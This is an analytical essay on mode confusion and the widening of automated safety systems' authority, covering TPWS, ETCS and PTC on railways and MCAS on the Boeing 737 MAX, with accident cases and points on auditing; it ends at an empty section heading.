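After several unnecessary automatic brake applications, a driver may mistake a necessary one for another fault. This is a form of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what state an automated system is in or what it is protecting against.

The simplest misreading is the mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an example. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of a textbook on human error, treats this as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

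### Pilots and flight computers

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aviation, where flight computers have many modes for climbing, descending and holding speed. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had already flown highly automated aircraft in service, and six were training to fly them.

In one test, pilots had to abort a take-off at a point when the automatic throttles would return the engines to take-off power unless the pilot disconnected them. Only four pilots responded correctly. Thirteen did not understand how the throttles behaved during take-off, and the other three knew the modes but could not apply that knowledge in time.

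In another test, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed. Its symbol disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to tell someone about a fault.

A flight computer can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a certain height or a protection limit, so pilots have to keep track of changes they did not make. Similarly, when a train's brakes come on automatically, the driver has to work out why.

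### One flashing light for several causes

The original TPWS panel had a single red light that flashed whenever the equipment applied the brakes. The light flashed if the train had passed a red signal or approached a signal or buffer stop too fast, or if the driver had been slow to acknowledge the AWS horn. The Train Protection Strategy Group noted that no alarm sounded to tell the driver that the train had passed a signal at danger. On trains older than TPWS, the panel was often outside the driver's main field of view.

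When a train brakes automatically, the driver's correct response depends on the cause. After passing a red signal, the driver must not move until the signaller gives permission, because another train may be about to use the track ahead. If the driver was only slow to press the button that acknowledges an Automatic Warning System (AWS) warning, nothing about the track ahead has changed.

Some signallers had a similar problem. On many signalling panels, engineers avoided expensive alterations by making a TPWS fault look like a failed signal lamp. The signaller then had to find out which it was before letting a train approach normally.

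When the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stops a train that has passed a signal at danger, the driver sometimes releases the brakes and drives on without permission. Railways call this "reset and continue". By the end of 2014, it had happened after 41 of the 929 such stops.

A case at Purley, south of London, shows how a driver can come to do this. RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) reconstructs the events of 18 August 2006:

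1. A freight driver was pushing 18 empty wagons out of a yard and into platform 4. TPWS had braked this driver's trains at Purley twice before, apparently for no reason, so the driver pressed a button that suspends the train stop for 60 seconds.
2. The train stopped in the platform, and the protection came back on a few seconds later.
3. The platform's signal was red, but the locomotive was too close for the driver to see it from the seat. The driver saw a green signal for the next platform, took it to be the right one and pulled away.
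4. TPWS stopped the train 35 metres past the red signal.
5. Less than a minute later, the driver set off again without calling the signaller.

The freight train forced its way through points that the signaller had set for a passenger train leaving the next platform. The passenger train's driver had seen the freight train and stopped in time. The signaller could not speak to the freight driver directly by radio, so he turned a signal ahead to red. The freight train stopped there, about 1.5 kilometres past the signal its driver had missed.

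TPWS should have held the brakes on for a minute. The driver avoided the wait by taking out and reinserting the key that switches on the cab controls, a shortcut that other freight drivers also used. The protection was therefore easier to bypass than its designers intended.

The driver could not explain driving on, but RAIB thought it likely that the driver had mistaken the stop for another false one. The driver had pressed the suspension button earlier, which probably added to the confusion, and two more green signals ahead seemed to confirm that the line was clear. The driver was sure the signal had been green, so a fault was the most natural explanation for the braking, and the flashing light gave the driver no reason to doubt it.

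Drivers' experience also made that explanation more believable. RSSB estimated at the time that TPWS braked trains about three times as often as drivers correctly reported. The unreported cases were at speed restrictions and buffer stops, so drivers had often seen the light flash without having passed a red signal.

### A panel that gives the reason

After Purley, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch recommended that the panel specifically identify a stop caused by passing a signal at danger, if reasonably practicable. It also wanted to prevent drivers from using the key as a reset.

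Researchers were already working on a better panel. RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, completed in 2007, tested a prototype in a simulator. On average, drivers correctly identified the cause of the braking 92% of the time, compared with 65% before.

A second project, RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, developed several panel designs. Its researchers recommended one for new trains, which the industry then made compulsory. This design has three indicator lights and a spoken warning when the train passes a red signal or goes too fast. It also stops drivers from switching the cab off and on again to release the brakes.

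The simulator tests measured whether drivers understood the stop, not what they did next. If drivers had misdiagnosed 35% of the 929 real stops, there would have been about 325 mistakes, eight times the number of reset-and-continue cases. The comparison is rough because a driver on a real railway may look back and see the red signal, but it suggests that many drivers who misread the light still called the signaller before moving. The rule probably caught many of the errors that the old panel allowed.

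### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The driver at Purley misunderstood equipment that was working, whereas on the Cambrian line in Wales the equipment failed while a screen in the control centre indicated that all was well.

The line uses ETCS, so drivers see their speed limit on a screen in the cab. Signallers at Machynlleth enter temporary speed limits into one computer, which passes them to a second computer that sends instructions to trains. In October 2017 there were seven such limits, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains how trains came to run without them:

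1. Just after 11 pm on 19 October, the second computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary limits from its memory.
2. The first computer should have sent the limits again. Part of its program had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, so it sent nothing.
3. The same part of the program kept the signallers' screen up to date. The screen went on displaying the old information, with green flags marking all seven limits as active.
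4. The signallers were supposed to check the screen before restarting the service. It showed the limits in place, and they let the trains run.

The next morning, three trains passed over the line and none of their drivers reported a problem. The fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported that the cab display was wrong. Nobody was hurt. But a view of the track that gives someone on a crossing 16 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h gives only six seconds at 80 km/h.

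The supplier had relied on the signallers' check to make the system safe enough. But the check was not independent, because the signallers' screen showed information from the program that had failed. They would have found a match however carefully they compared the screen with a printed list.

There were two clues. After a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear, and come back one at a time as the computers confirm each limit. This time they all came back at once, already green, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for the difference. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

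The rules also required the drivers to read weekly notices that listed the speed limits. A conventional line would have had warning signs beside the track as well, but on the Cambrian line the cab screen had replaced them. RAIB thought drivers might rely on the displayed speed over what they remembered from the notices. This seems likely, since three of the four drivers did not report that the limits were missing.

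After the failure, staff at Machynlleth began checking the limits against a separate data logger after each restart and confirming every day that trains were receiving them. RAIB also asked the supplier for a technical fix. On a French high-speed line, engineers had already changed a related system, for a different reason, to store the limits in memory that survives a restart. The supplier had not thought the change necessary in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check.

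A display can also guard against this kind of failure by removing its green flags and sounding an alarm whenever the other computer has not recently confirmed the limits. The alarm matters because people can fail to notice that a symbol has disappeared, as the pilots' experience shows. When RAIB published its findings, Simon French, then the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said that digital railways must detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

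TPWS has a similar weakness. Most of the equipment on trains tests itself only when a driver switches on the cab, about every four hours on average. The Train Protection Strategy Group decided that new control units should also test themselves while the train is running and alert the driver to a fault.

The Cambrian lines have had more recent problems. In September 2026 RAIB began a preliminary examination of a wrong-side failure of ETCS near Welshpool. In the fatal collision at Talerddig in October 2024, an electrical fault stopped the train's automatic equipment from dropping sand on the slippery rails to improve grip. The driver could have released sand manually, but Lancefield, in *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system*, reports that the driver said this had "not occurred to them". The driver may have forgotten the manual control under pressure, in which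 case this was not mode confusion. But a driver who believes the automatic equipment is working has little reason to use the manual control.

### When a speed cap looks like full protection

American train crews sometimes have to drive at "restricted speed", for example when entering a section of track that another train may occupy. They must go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see, and never faster than 20 mph. Positive train control (PTC) has a Restricted Mode for these movements. On many railroads it enforces only the upper limit, and it cannot detect a standing train or a wrongly set switch.

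In September 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* warned that some crews were relying on the positive train control (PTC) limit to satisfy the whole restricted speed rule. It listed seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 that appeared to involve crews breaking restricted speed rules or disobeying related signals. One of these collisions, in December 2025, derailed passenger equipment and injured passengers and crew.

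A train's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the difference between the cap and the rule can be large. Suppose a train needs ten car lengths to stop from 20 mph. The table does not include the crew's reaction time.

| Clear track the crew can see | Distance in which the train must be able to stop | Highest speed the rule allows | Speed PTC allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 car lengths | 10 car lengths | 20 mph | 20 mph |
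| 10 car lengths | 5 car lengths | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 5 car lengths | 2.5 car lengths | 10 mph | 20 mph |

In the last case, a crew travelling at 20 mph that saw a standing train five car lengths away would still hit it at about 14 mph.

The speeds of the seven collisions only partly fit the agency's explanation. Five happened at 12 to 20 mph, where a 20 mph cap would not have intervened. The other two happened at 27 and 30 mph, so those crews cannot simply have been trusting a working 20 mph limit. The agency based its account on preliminary investigations and did not say which crews had relied on PTC. It also named other causes, including distraction and failing to slow down in poor visibility.

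Railroads may also have been slow to notice the problem. The Federal Railroad Administration found that railroads' tests of crews in PTC territory often did not properly check whether trains could stop within half the visible distance. A railroad that mainly tests whether crews stay under the 20 mph cap could make the same mistake as a crew that relies on it.

### Who is responsible in each ETCS mode

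ETCS also divides the work between driver and equipment differently at different times. Its standard defines more than a dozen modes, and the table describes the most relevant ones. The speeds it lists are the standard's defaults.

| Mode | What the equipment supervises | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Speed, and the distance to the end of the movement authority | Drive within the limits on the screen |
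| On sight | The same, with a ceiling of 30 km/h | Look for trains or obstructions on the track ahead |
| Staff responsible | Mainly a ceiling of 40 km/h | Follow the signaller's instructions and check that the way is clear |
| Shunting | Mainly a ceiling of 30 km/h | Follow shunting signals or instructions from ground staff |
| Unfitted | A ceiling speed only | Obey lineside signals, sometimes with protection from an older system such as TPWS |
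| Isolation | Nothing | Drive without any protection from ETCS |

ETCS has a separate "trip" mode for emergency braking after a train passes the end of its movement authority. Once the train has stopped, the driver must acknowledge the trip before doing anything else. The driver therefore learns more from this mode than from the original TPWS light, but still has to find out why the train passed that point.

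On sight mode is the closest equivalent to PTC's Restricted Mode. In full supervision, the signalling has normally established that the track is clear to the end of the movement authority. When the train is running on sight, another train may be standing within that distance, and only the driver can see it. The train handles the same way and the screen still displays a speed limit, so a driver could easily rely too much on that limit.

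ETCS shows a symbol for each mode and prompts the driver to acknowledge a change to on-sight mode, but this is as weak a test of understanding as pressing the AWS button. A symbol also helps only if the driver remembers what it means. Only five of the 20 qualified airline pilots in the simulator study expected both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off. A message such as "track ahead may be occupied" would rely less on the driver's memory, because it states the danger that the equipment does not cover.

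Full supervision can mislead drivers too. The equipment enforces the limits it has received, and on the Cambrian line seven of them were missing.

### Has training solved the problem?

Railways have often responded to mode confusion with more training. The Purley driver had received some TPWS training in 1999 and three safety briefings before the incident. But the training was poor. The company's 1999 video did not mention that drivers must contact the signaller after TPWS stops a train, and the manager who assessed the driver had never received any TPWS training. Purley is therefore weak evidence that good training would not prevent mode confusion.

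When one British train company first tested its drivers on TPWS scenarios in a simulator, common errors included not realising that TPWS had applied the brakes, switching the cab off and on, and isolating the equipment. When the signaller asked whether they had isolated TPWS, drivers often answered that they had not but would do it now, as if the question were an instruction. The Train Protection Strategy Group said that these drivers may have known the rules but failed to recognise when to apply them. The three pilots who understood the throttle modes but could not use that knowledge had the same difficulty.

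Practice helps with routine tasks. In the pilot study, all 14 pilots with experience of automated aircraft could program a particular change of altitude, while five of the six newcomers could not describe how to do it. But experience made much less difference to most of the other tasks, and many experienced pilots struggled with the rare emergencies. Automatic stops after a SPAD are also rare. Britain has only about one every five days, so most drivers will never experience one. They can practise only in a simulator, and few train companies had one when TPWS was introduced.

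Training appears to have helped reduce reset-and-continue cases. There were 30 by the end of 2008 and 11 more in the next six years. If stops occurred at their 2005–2014 average rate throughout, about 6% led to a reset-and-continue case in the earlier period and about 2.5% in the later one. That is a substantial improvement, although drivers were still making the mistake. But the industry had also made it easier to report harmless brake applications, reduced unnecessary ones at buffer stops, and begun to introduce the new panel, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from training.

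The American advisory relies almost entirely on training, supervision and testing. Reminding crews that PTC does not detect standing trains will probably have a limited effect, because many of them must already know it. The agency's more promising proposals are to use realistic training scenarios and to run more tests on trains following others into occupied track. These would give crews practice in the situation where they make mistakes and show railroads how often those mistakes happen.

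Better displays were slow to arrive in Britain because changing old trains was expensive. The improved TPWS panel added very little to the price of a new train, but the industry concluded that fitting it to existing ones was not reasonably practicable and left the decision to each company. The safety benefit was probably too small to justify the expense. In 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group estimated that removing all the remaining accident risk that TPWS could influence would justify spending about £2.4 million a year. RSSB had earlier estimated that reset and continue caused a loss of benefit equal to 13% of the remaining SPAD risk. Applying that share to the later figure gives a rough total of £300,000 a year to cover all the older cabs in the country. It would have been much cheaper to design the original panel to show drivers the reason for each stop.

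## How does a narrow mandate become a broad one?

The flashing TPWS light had several meanings partly because TPWS did more than its inventors planned. They intended it to limit collisions after a train passed a red signal. By the time the programme was complete, TPWS also braked trains that approached some speed restrictions too fast.

A machine's mandate can widen in four ways, and each leaves a different gap in the evidence that supported the original grant.

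| How the mandate widens | Example | What the earlier evidence may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| More places | Engineers expected to fit TPWS at 20% of signals and fitted it at 42% | Little, if the new places resemble the old ones |
| A new trigger | TPWS began to brake trains before speed restrictions | How common the danger is, and how often the machine is wrong |
| More force | MCAS, a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, gained the power to move part of the tail four times as far | How much harm a false intervention does |
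| A lost human check | Pilots could not stop MCAS by pulling back on the controls | Whether the operator can correct the machine's mistakes |

Extending an automated system's mandate is tempting because most of the money has already been spent. Once every train carried TPWS, protecting another site needed only equipment on the track.

### TPWS at speed restrictions

Thompson (2003) reports that Britain had seven fatal derailments caused by trains taking curves much too fast between 1967 and 1980, and none in the next two decades. The paper, *Submission to Her Majesty's Railway Inspectorate (HMRI)*, is a request by Network Rail to be excused from part of the 1999 Regulations. Those Regulations extended TPWS to speed restrictions where trains approach at 60 mph or more and must slow by at least a third. The Train Protection Strategy Group estimates that this covers about 1,150 permanent restrictions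 and 50 long-lasting temporary ones.

TPWS checks a train's speed at one fixed point and has only one timer setting for all passenger trains. This works well before a red signal because drivers learn to approach one gently in any train. Drivers have no such custom for speed restrictions, where a driver whose train has good brakes can properly slow down later than one whose train has poor brakes.

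The mildest reduction that the Regulations cover is from 60 mph to 40 mph. A train braking at 12%g needs about 170 metres to slow that much, so an automatic brake has to come on at least that far before the restriction. At that point, a driver braking steadily at 6%g will be doing 51 mph, one braking at 9%g will be doing 56 mph, and one who has forgotten the restriction will still be doing 60 mph. A competent driver of a modern train may therefore be going only 4 mph slower than one who needs to be stopped, even before allowing for the time the brakes take to build up.

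The designers set the equipment for the fastest trains at each site, where the risk was highest. A slower train can therefore be going too fast for the restriction and still pass the check. Rail Engineer reports that several installations at speed restrictions have failed to meet the requirement.

TPWS was invented to stop trains that pass a signal at danger when the driver has taken no action, and in 2004 and 2005 it did this about six times a month. In the same period it braked trains at permanent speed restrictions 59 times a month on average, roughly ten times as often, and the Train Protection Strategy Group regarded many of these stops as unnecessary.

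The danger they addressed was small. Thompson estimated that derailments from speeding caused between 0.03 and 0.3 deaths a year across the network, counting injuries as fractions of a death. If TPWS at speed restrictions removed all of that risk, the benefit would be £54,000 to £540,000 a year at the later British value of £1.8 million per death, or about £75 to £760 for each brake application. That benefit has to cover the cost of the delay and the equipment, although avoiding damage to trains and track would add to it.

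By 2015 the industry's risk model put the remaining risk from speeding at 0.02 deaths a year. The 2003 estimate suggests that the risk was already low before TPWS, so the 2015 figure alone doesn't show that TPWS was working well.

The industry worried more about how unnecessary stops might affect drivers' responses to stops at red signals. By July 2003, TPWS had correctly stopped a train in 73 SPADs where the driver had not acted. In nine of them, the driver thought the stop was a mistake, cancelled it and drove on. Network Rail feared that more stops at speed restrictions would make this more common. Nobody has shown how strong the link is, and only about half the permanent restrictions had TPWS when those nine cases occurred. But the fear was reasonable, since the same light flashed for both kinds of stop.

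### Trying to withdraw it

Analysts concluded in 2005–06 that unnecessary stops at speed restrictions would have to fall by more than half to significantly reduce drivers' tendency to reset and continue. They thought Network Rail could achieve this by removing TPWS from up to 400 sites on gentle curves. ORR exempted curves that had no points and where a train at the permitted speed would put only limited sideways force on the track.

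The plan then failed for practical reasons. When Network Rail checked its detailed records, only a few sites met the conditions. Meanwhile, drivers had learned where the troublesome sites were and changed how they approached them. Between November 2012 and October 2014, stops averaged 36 a month, 39% lower than before, so the group saw little chance of a further large reduction and abandoned the programme. Network Rail now concentrates on sites that stop three or more trains in a year.

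The 39% fall was less than the 50% the analysts had thought necessary, so by that standard the problem remained. Much of the improvement came from people adapting to a badly fitting machine. The exemption legally allowed the industry to withdraw, but it came after the equipment was in place and on terms that few sites could meet.

### A proposal stopped in time

Network Rail had more success with temporary speed restrictions, because it objected before fitting TPWS at most of them. The Regulations covered any temporary restriction that lasted more than three months and met the same speed conditions. Of the 4,950 imposed in 2002, 251 qualified. At that rate, staff would have had to install, test and later remove TPWS at about 250 sites every year.

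Thompson estimated that this would prevent at most 0.026 deaths a year, and that the risk to staff working on the track might cancel out that benefit. Preventing one death would have cost at least £87 million, nearly 50 times the value the industry used for preventing a death in 2015.

The possible effect on drivers strengthens the case. TPWS at signals was expected to prevent about 2.3 deaths a year. If extra stops at temporary restrictions had made it just over 1% less effective at signals, the loss would have outweighed the extension's entire benefit. A cost-benefit study of only the new sites would not have counted that loss.

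The evidence for using TPWS at signals was also much stronger than the evidence for using it at speed restrictions. Thompson compared SPADs at signals covered by the TPWS programme. Of the 224 that happened with TPWS working on both the train and the signal, 1.8% caused track damage or something worse, compared with 6.8% of the other 605. Network Rail had no comparable record of success at speed restrictions.

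Network Rail asked for a permanent exemption for all temporary restrictions. The Health and Safety Executive's *Train Operators' Certificate* covers only those in place for up to 12 months and attaches a condition. ORR's *Train protection system exemptions* dates the decision to 24 December 2003, a week before the deadline for fitting TPWS. The 12-month limit was a sensible compromise because it spared the railway most of the repeated work and kept the protection where a "temporary" restriction had become almost permanent.

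### A warning with too many meanings

AWS had gone through a similar expansion. Its horn originally warned drivers about signals. Railways later placed the same type of magnet before speed restrictions and some level crossings, so the horn could warn of any of these, but the system gained no more power over the train.

In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, written for the industry's safety body, McLeod, Walker and Mills studied the effects. They surveyed 277 drivers, rode in cabs, examined incident reports and worked through 20 situations in which a driver might misread a warning.

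More than three-quarters of the drivers had met an unexpected AWS magnet, and 16% had been confused about what a warning meant. About a third of the places where that confusion arose used AWS for something other than a signal. 56% of the drivers had at some time cancelled a warning automatically. In a small sample from a train's data recorder, the driver pressed the button before the horn started on seven of 11 occasions.

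One of the 20 situations shows how the extension could cause a SPAD (signal passed at danger). The track has an AWS (Automatic Warning System) magnet because the speed limit drops from 90 mph. But trains on that stretch cannot reach 90 mph, and drivers know from experience that they don't need to brake when the horn sounds. One day the signal just before the magnet is at caution. The driver cancels two horns, one for the signal and one for the speed limit, and the visual reminder in the cab could refer to either. If the driver connects it with the familiar speed limit, the train may reach the next signal, which is red, without braking.

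McLeod and colleagues concluded that extending AWS beyond signals should be assumed to have made drivers less reliable. They did not measure by how much, or compare the harm with the derailments that the extra warnings may have prevented, so the study does not show that the extension was a mistake. The drivers thought the railway would be less safe if AWS went back to covering signals alone.

One remedy McLeod and colleagues suggested was to use TPWS instead of AWS as the main protection at permanent speed restrictions. This would have made the AWS horn less ambiguous, but it would have increased reliance on TPWS, which was already causing unnecessary stops. Specialists in each system had a reason to prefer that the other be used.

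### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A poorly extended mandate mostly caused delay and irritation at British speed restrictions, but on the Boeing 737 MAX it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines made the controls feel lighter than safety rules allow, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

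Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep, fast turns that airline pilots almost never fly. It would act only if the wings met the air at a high angle and the aircraft was under a high g-load, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to correct it. Because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-load condition, because a slow aircraft can come close to stalling without any unusual load. As a result, a false reading from a single angle sensor could set MCAS off in ordinary flight.

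The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS would activate again if the sensor still gave a high reading. If they reversed only part of each movement, the remainders added up.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false angle reading, killing 157. The original version of MCAS would probably not have acted on either flight, because neither aircraft was in a high-g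 turn.

Boeing had counted on pilots to notice and correct an unwanted movement within seconds, but it had made this harder for them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS because pilots would be pulling back during the turns MCAS was built for. The flight manuals did not explain MCAS. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS malfunction had left out the other alarms that a bad angle sensor would set off.

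The safety assessment did not keep up with the design. According to Indonesia's investigators, Boeing had assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would fully correct each of them. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the increase in power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not, so they had judged an earlier version of the system.

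Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot push harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing kept the low-speed function, so extending MCAS to low speeds may have been justified, but it was a mistake to do so without these limits.

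### When a mandate is too narrow

Refusing to extend a machine's authority can also kill people. On 25 April 2005 a commuter train entered a curve at Amagasaki, near Osaka, at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70 km/h. It derailed and hit an apartment building, killing 107 people, including the driver. Japanese investigators found that the driver was running late after overshooting a station and was probably preoccupied with how the railway would punish the mistake. The line's equipment could stop a train at a red signal but did not check its speed before the curve. A newer system that could have done so was being installed.

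On 24 July 2013, a train from Madrid derailed outside Santiago de Compostela, killing 80 people. It had reached a curve at 179 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The driver had been on the phone to the conductor about the route. The European Train Control System (ETCS) covered most of the new line but stopped about four kilometres before the curve, and the operator had already switched it off on these trains because of technical problems. The older Spanish system guarded against missed signals but did not enforce the speed limit on the curve.

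Britain's much-criticised rule would have covered both curves. Trains approached the Amagasaki curve at up to 120 km/h (75 mph) and had to slow by 42%. At Santiago they approached at 200 km/h (124 mph) and had to slow by 60%.

The trigger also works far better for large speed reductions than for small ones. At Santiago, emergency braking at 12%g would have had to start about 1,100 metres before the curve. At that point, a driver braking at 6%g would have been doing 95 mph and one braking at 9%g about 110 mph. A driver who had forgotten the curve could still have been doing 124 mph. The gap between a competent driver of a modern train, braking at 9%g, and the one in trouble is about 14 mph, compared with 4 mph where the limit drops from 60 to 40 mph. A rule that covered only severe reductions might have prevented the worst accidents with far fewer unnecessary stops.

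British trains have recently come close to a similar accident. RAIB's *Overspeeding at Grantham South Junction, 26 September 2025* (2026) describes six occasions between April 2022 and December 2025 when passenger trains took low-speed turnouts much too fast. At Spital Junction in Peterborough, one train crossed the points at 76 mph, where the limit was 30 mph or less. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 11. Overspeeding* (2026) concludes that the train was close to the speed at which it would have overturned.

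Network Rail responded at Spital by changing the signal so it would clear only to yellow, which should make drivers expect a red signal next. It made the same change at Grantham South Junction after a train took the 25 mph turnout there at about 55 mph in February 2025. Seven months later, another driver slowed correctly for the yellow signal and stayed below 30 mph for about 350 metres. The driver then accelerated, probably in response to a green signal for the other line, and crossed the turnout at 56 mph. RAIB had already warned ORR about relying completely on drivers to control this risk.

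These incidents cast doubt on the low official estimate of the danger. A risk of 0.02 deaths a year equals one accident that kills 20 people every 1,000 years. Suppose that an event like the one at Spital in 2022 happens once a decade, and that one in 20 of them kills 20 people. The risk would then be 0.1 deaths a year, five times the estimate. Those figures are guesses, but the industry does not have much better ones. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2025) acknowledges that there is less data on such incidents and plans to collect more before choosing new equipment. It also aims to address the limits of TPWS in controlling speed.

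Warnings have not been enough either. In October 2018 a train ran through a 20 mph emergency restriction at Sandy, in Bedfordshire, at about 121 mph. The driver had received audible and visual warnings but was distracted.

### A test for extending a mandate

These cases suggest four conditions for giving a machine more authority:

1. The hazard is of known size. An estimate should draw on near misses and on what could happen in the worst case, because a lack of recent deaths says little about a rare disaster.
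2. The trigger fits the hazard. There should be a clear gap between what competent operators do and what the machine treats as dangerous.
3. Someone makes a fresh safety assessment of the whole system. It should cover repeated interventions, any human check that the change weakens, and the effect on the machine's existing work.
4. There is a way back. Whoever approves the extension should decide beforehand what evidence would end it, and should be able to end it without losing the original protection.

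The first condition is the hardest to apply fairly. Japanese courts acquitted executives of the railway that ran the Amagasaki line, finding that they could not have been expected to recognise the danger of that curve. A strict demand for proof could therefore block useful protection until after a disaster. But engineers can calculate, before any accident, whether a train that fails to slow for a curve would overturn. When the possible harm is that severe, a rough estimate should be enough to justify a limited extension.

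The fourth condition makes it safer to act on a rough estimate. *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* let the regulator attach conditions and a time limit to an exemption. Regulators could likewise make an extension lapse unless its supporters show that it is working. Trials at a few sites would serve the same purpose more cheaply than fitting 1,150 sites and then trying to remove the equipment from 400.

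The NTSB's 2023 proposals for American positive train control (PTC) show how the conditions separate stronger extensions from weaker ones. FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next level* lists the main proposals, and Mass Transit's *NTSB calls on FRA to formulate plan to incorporate new technology* describes the safety gaps that prompted them.

| Proposal | How it would widen the mandate | What still needs checking |
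|---|---|---|
| Switch PTC back on automatically after shunting | Hardly at all, because it restores existing protection | Whether the equipment can tell that shunting has finished |
| Locate the rear of the train ahead | A new trigger | Whether the position is accurate enough to avoid unnecessary stops |
| Prevent trains from hitting the end of the track in passenger terminals | More places | Whether it would brake trains whose drivers are already stopping |
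| Enforce the limits that protect track workers | A stronger check on what dispatchers and workers agree | Whether workers can release the track promptly when they finish |

The case for switching PTC back on automatically is strongest, because railroads already know how PTC performs on the main line and crews now have to remember to switch it back on themselves. Protection in terminals also addresses a proven danger. In 2016 a commuter train ran into the end of the track at Hoboken, New Jersey, and killed a woman on the platform. But British trains braked unnecessarily at buffer stops until Network Rail adjusted the equipment, so American railroads should expect to make similar adjustments. Locating the rear of a train would address the collisions at restricted speed that PTC now misses, but of the three changes it depends most on unproven technology.

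Britain's low-speed turnouts meet the first two conditions well enough to justify a trial. A train can come close to overturning there, and driving at 76 mph towards a 30 mph turnout is far outside normal practice. The equipment would have to be connected to the signalling so that it switched on only when the signaller had set the slower route. Thompson warned in 2003 that such connections are complex and can introduce new risks, which is a reason to begin with the few junctions where a mistake could overturn a train.

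## How should the use of this authority be audited?

A regulator can end a trial that is going badly only if somebody has recorded what the machine did. Railways keep counts of interventions and faults, data from onboard recorders, and incident reports. These records are good evidence of how often a machine acts or breaks down, but much weaker evidence of whether it needed to act.

### What American railroads report

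Every three months, each American railroad that controls track equipped with positive train control (PTC) must complete a standard Federal Railroad Administration form, the *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance*, which has codes for five kinds of event.

| Code | What the railroad counts | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I, initialisation failure | PTC did not start, and no later attempt worked before the train entered PTC territory | Whether the train ran anyway |
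| C, cut-out | A person or the system itself disabled PTC, or part of it, on the way | Whether there was a good reason |
| M, malfunction | PTC failed to do something that the law or the railroad's safety plan requires | How dangerous the failure was |
| E, enforcement | PTC intervened | Whether it needed to |
| P, prevented accident | PTC intervened, and it is "reasonable to assume" that this prevented an accident or incident | What would really have happened |

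For failures to start, cut-outs and malfunctions, the railroad also enters whether the problem came from the locomotive, the trackside equipment, communications, the central computers or something outside PTC. It gives separate figures for each stretch of track and for each other railroad that runs trains there.

A second sheet turns the counts into rates. The railroad enters how many times crews were due to start PTC and how many miles trains ran under it. In FRA's sample form, which uses invented figures, locomotive faults on one stretch of track stop PTC from starting 20 times for the owner and 18 times for a visiting railroad. But the owner had 15,000 scheduled starts and the visitor only 1,000, so the failure rates are 0.13% and 1.8%.

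The form has no code for a false intervention. If a railroad reports 1,000 enforcements and five prevented accidents, there is no way to tell from the form whether the other 995 stops were needless or corrected real mistakes that would have ended harmlessly. The estimate of unnecessary PTC stops described earlier came from help-desk tickets instead.

A 2021 rule required railroads to report on positive train control (PTC) twice a year instead of once, and to include information about its benefits as well as its failures. Later that year Congress wrote the reporting requirement into law and made it quarterly. In the Federal Register notice *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) said it was keeping the quarterly schedule because the figures help it spot stretches of track where failures are rising and choose audit targets.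 The notice gives no national totals, and a railroad can ask the FRA to keep its figures confidential. Publishing the counts with the train-miles would let outsiders check the claims that railroads make for PTC.

FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) then removed the twice-yearly reporting rule, effective 31 July 2025. The rule duplicated the quarterly reports that railroads still have to file. The repeal also left the better wording in force. The old rule required railroads to count instances in which PTC "prevented an accident", which nobody can observe, while the law requires only a reasonable assumption that it did.

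The 2021 rule also changed how railroads get approval to modify PTC. According to the FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems*, a railroad must file a "request for amendment" before it makes certain changes to a certified system or its safety plan. The request must explain how the change would affect safety-critical functions and how the railroad has dealt with any new hazards. The FRA then has 45 days to decide.

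The quarterly form has no field for the software version, so it is hard to link reported enforcements to the version that was approved. If enforcements double on one line after an update, an auditor has to match the dates to see whether the update might be responsible. This is harder when only some of the trains on that line have the new software.

### Five failures in 1,770

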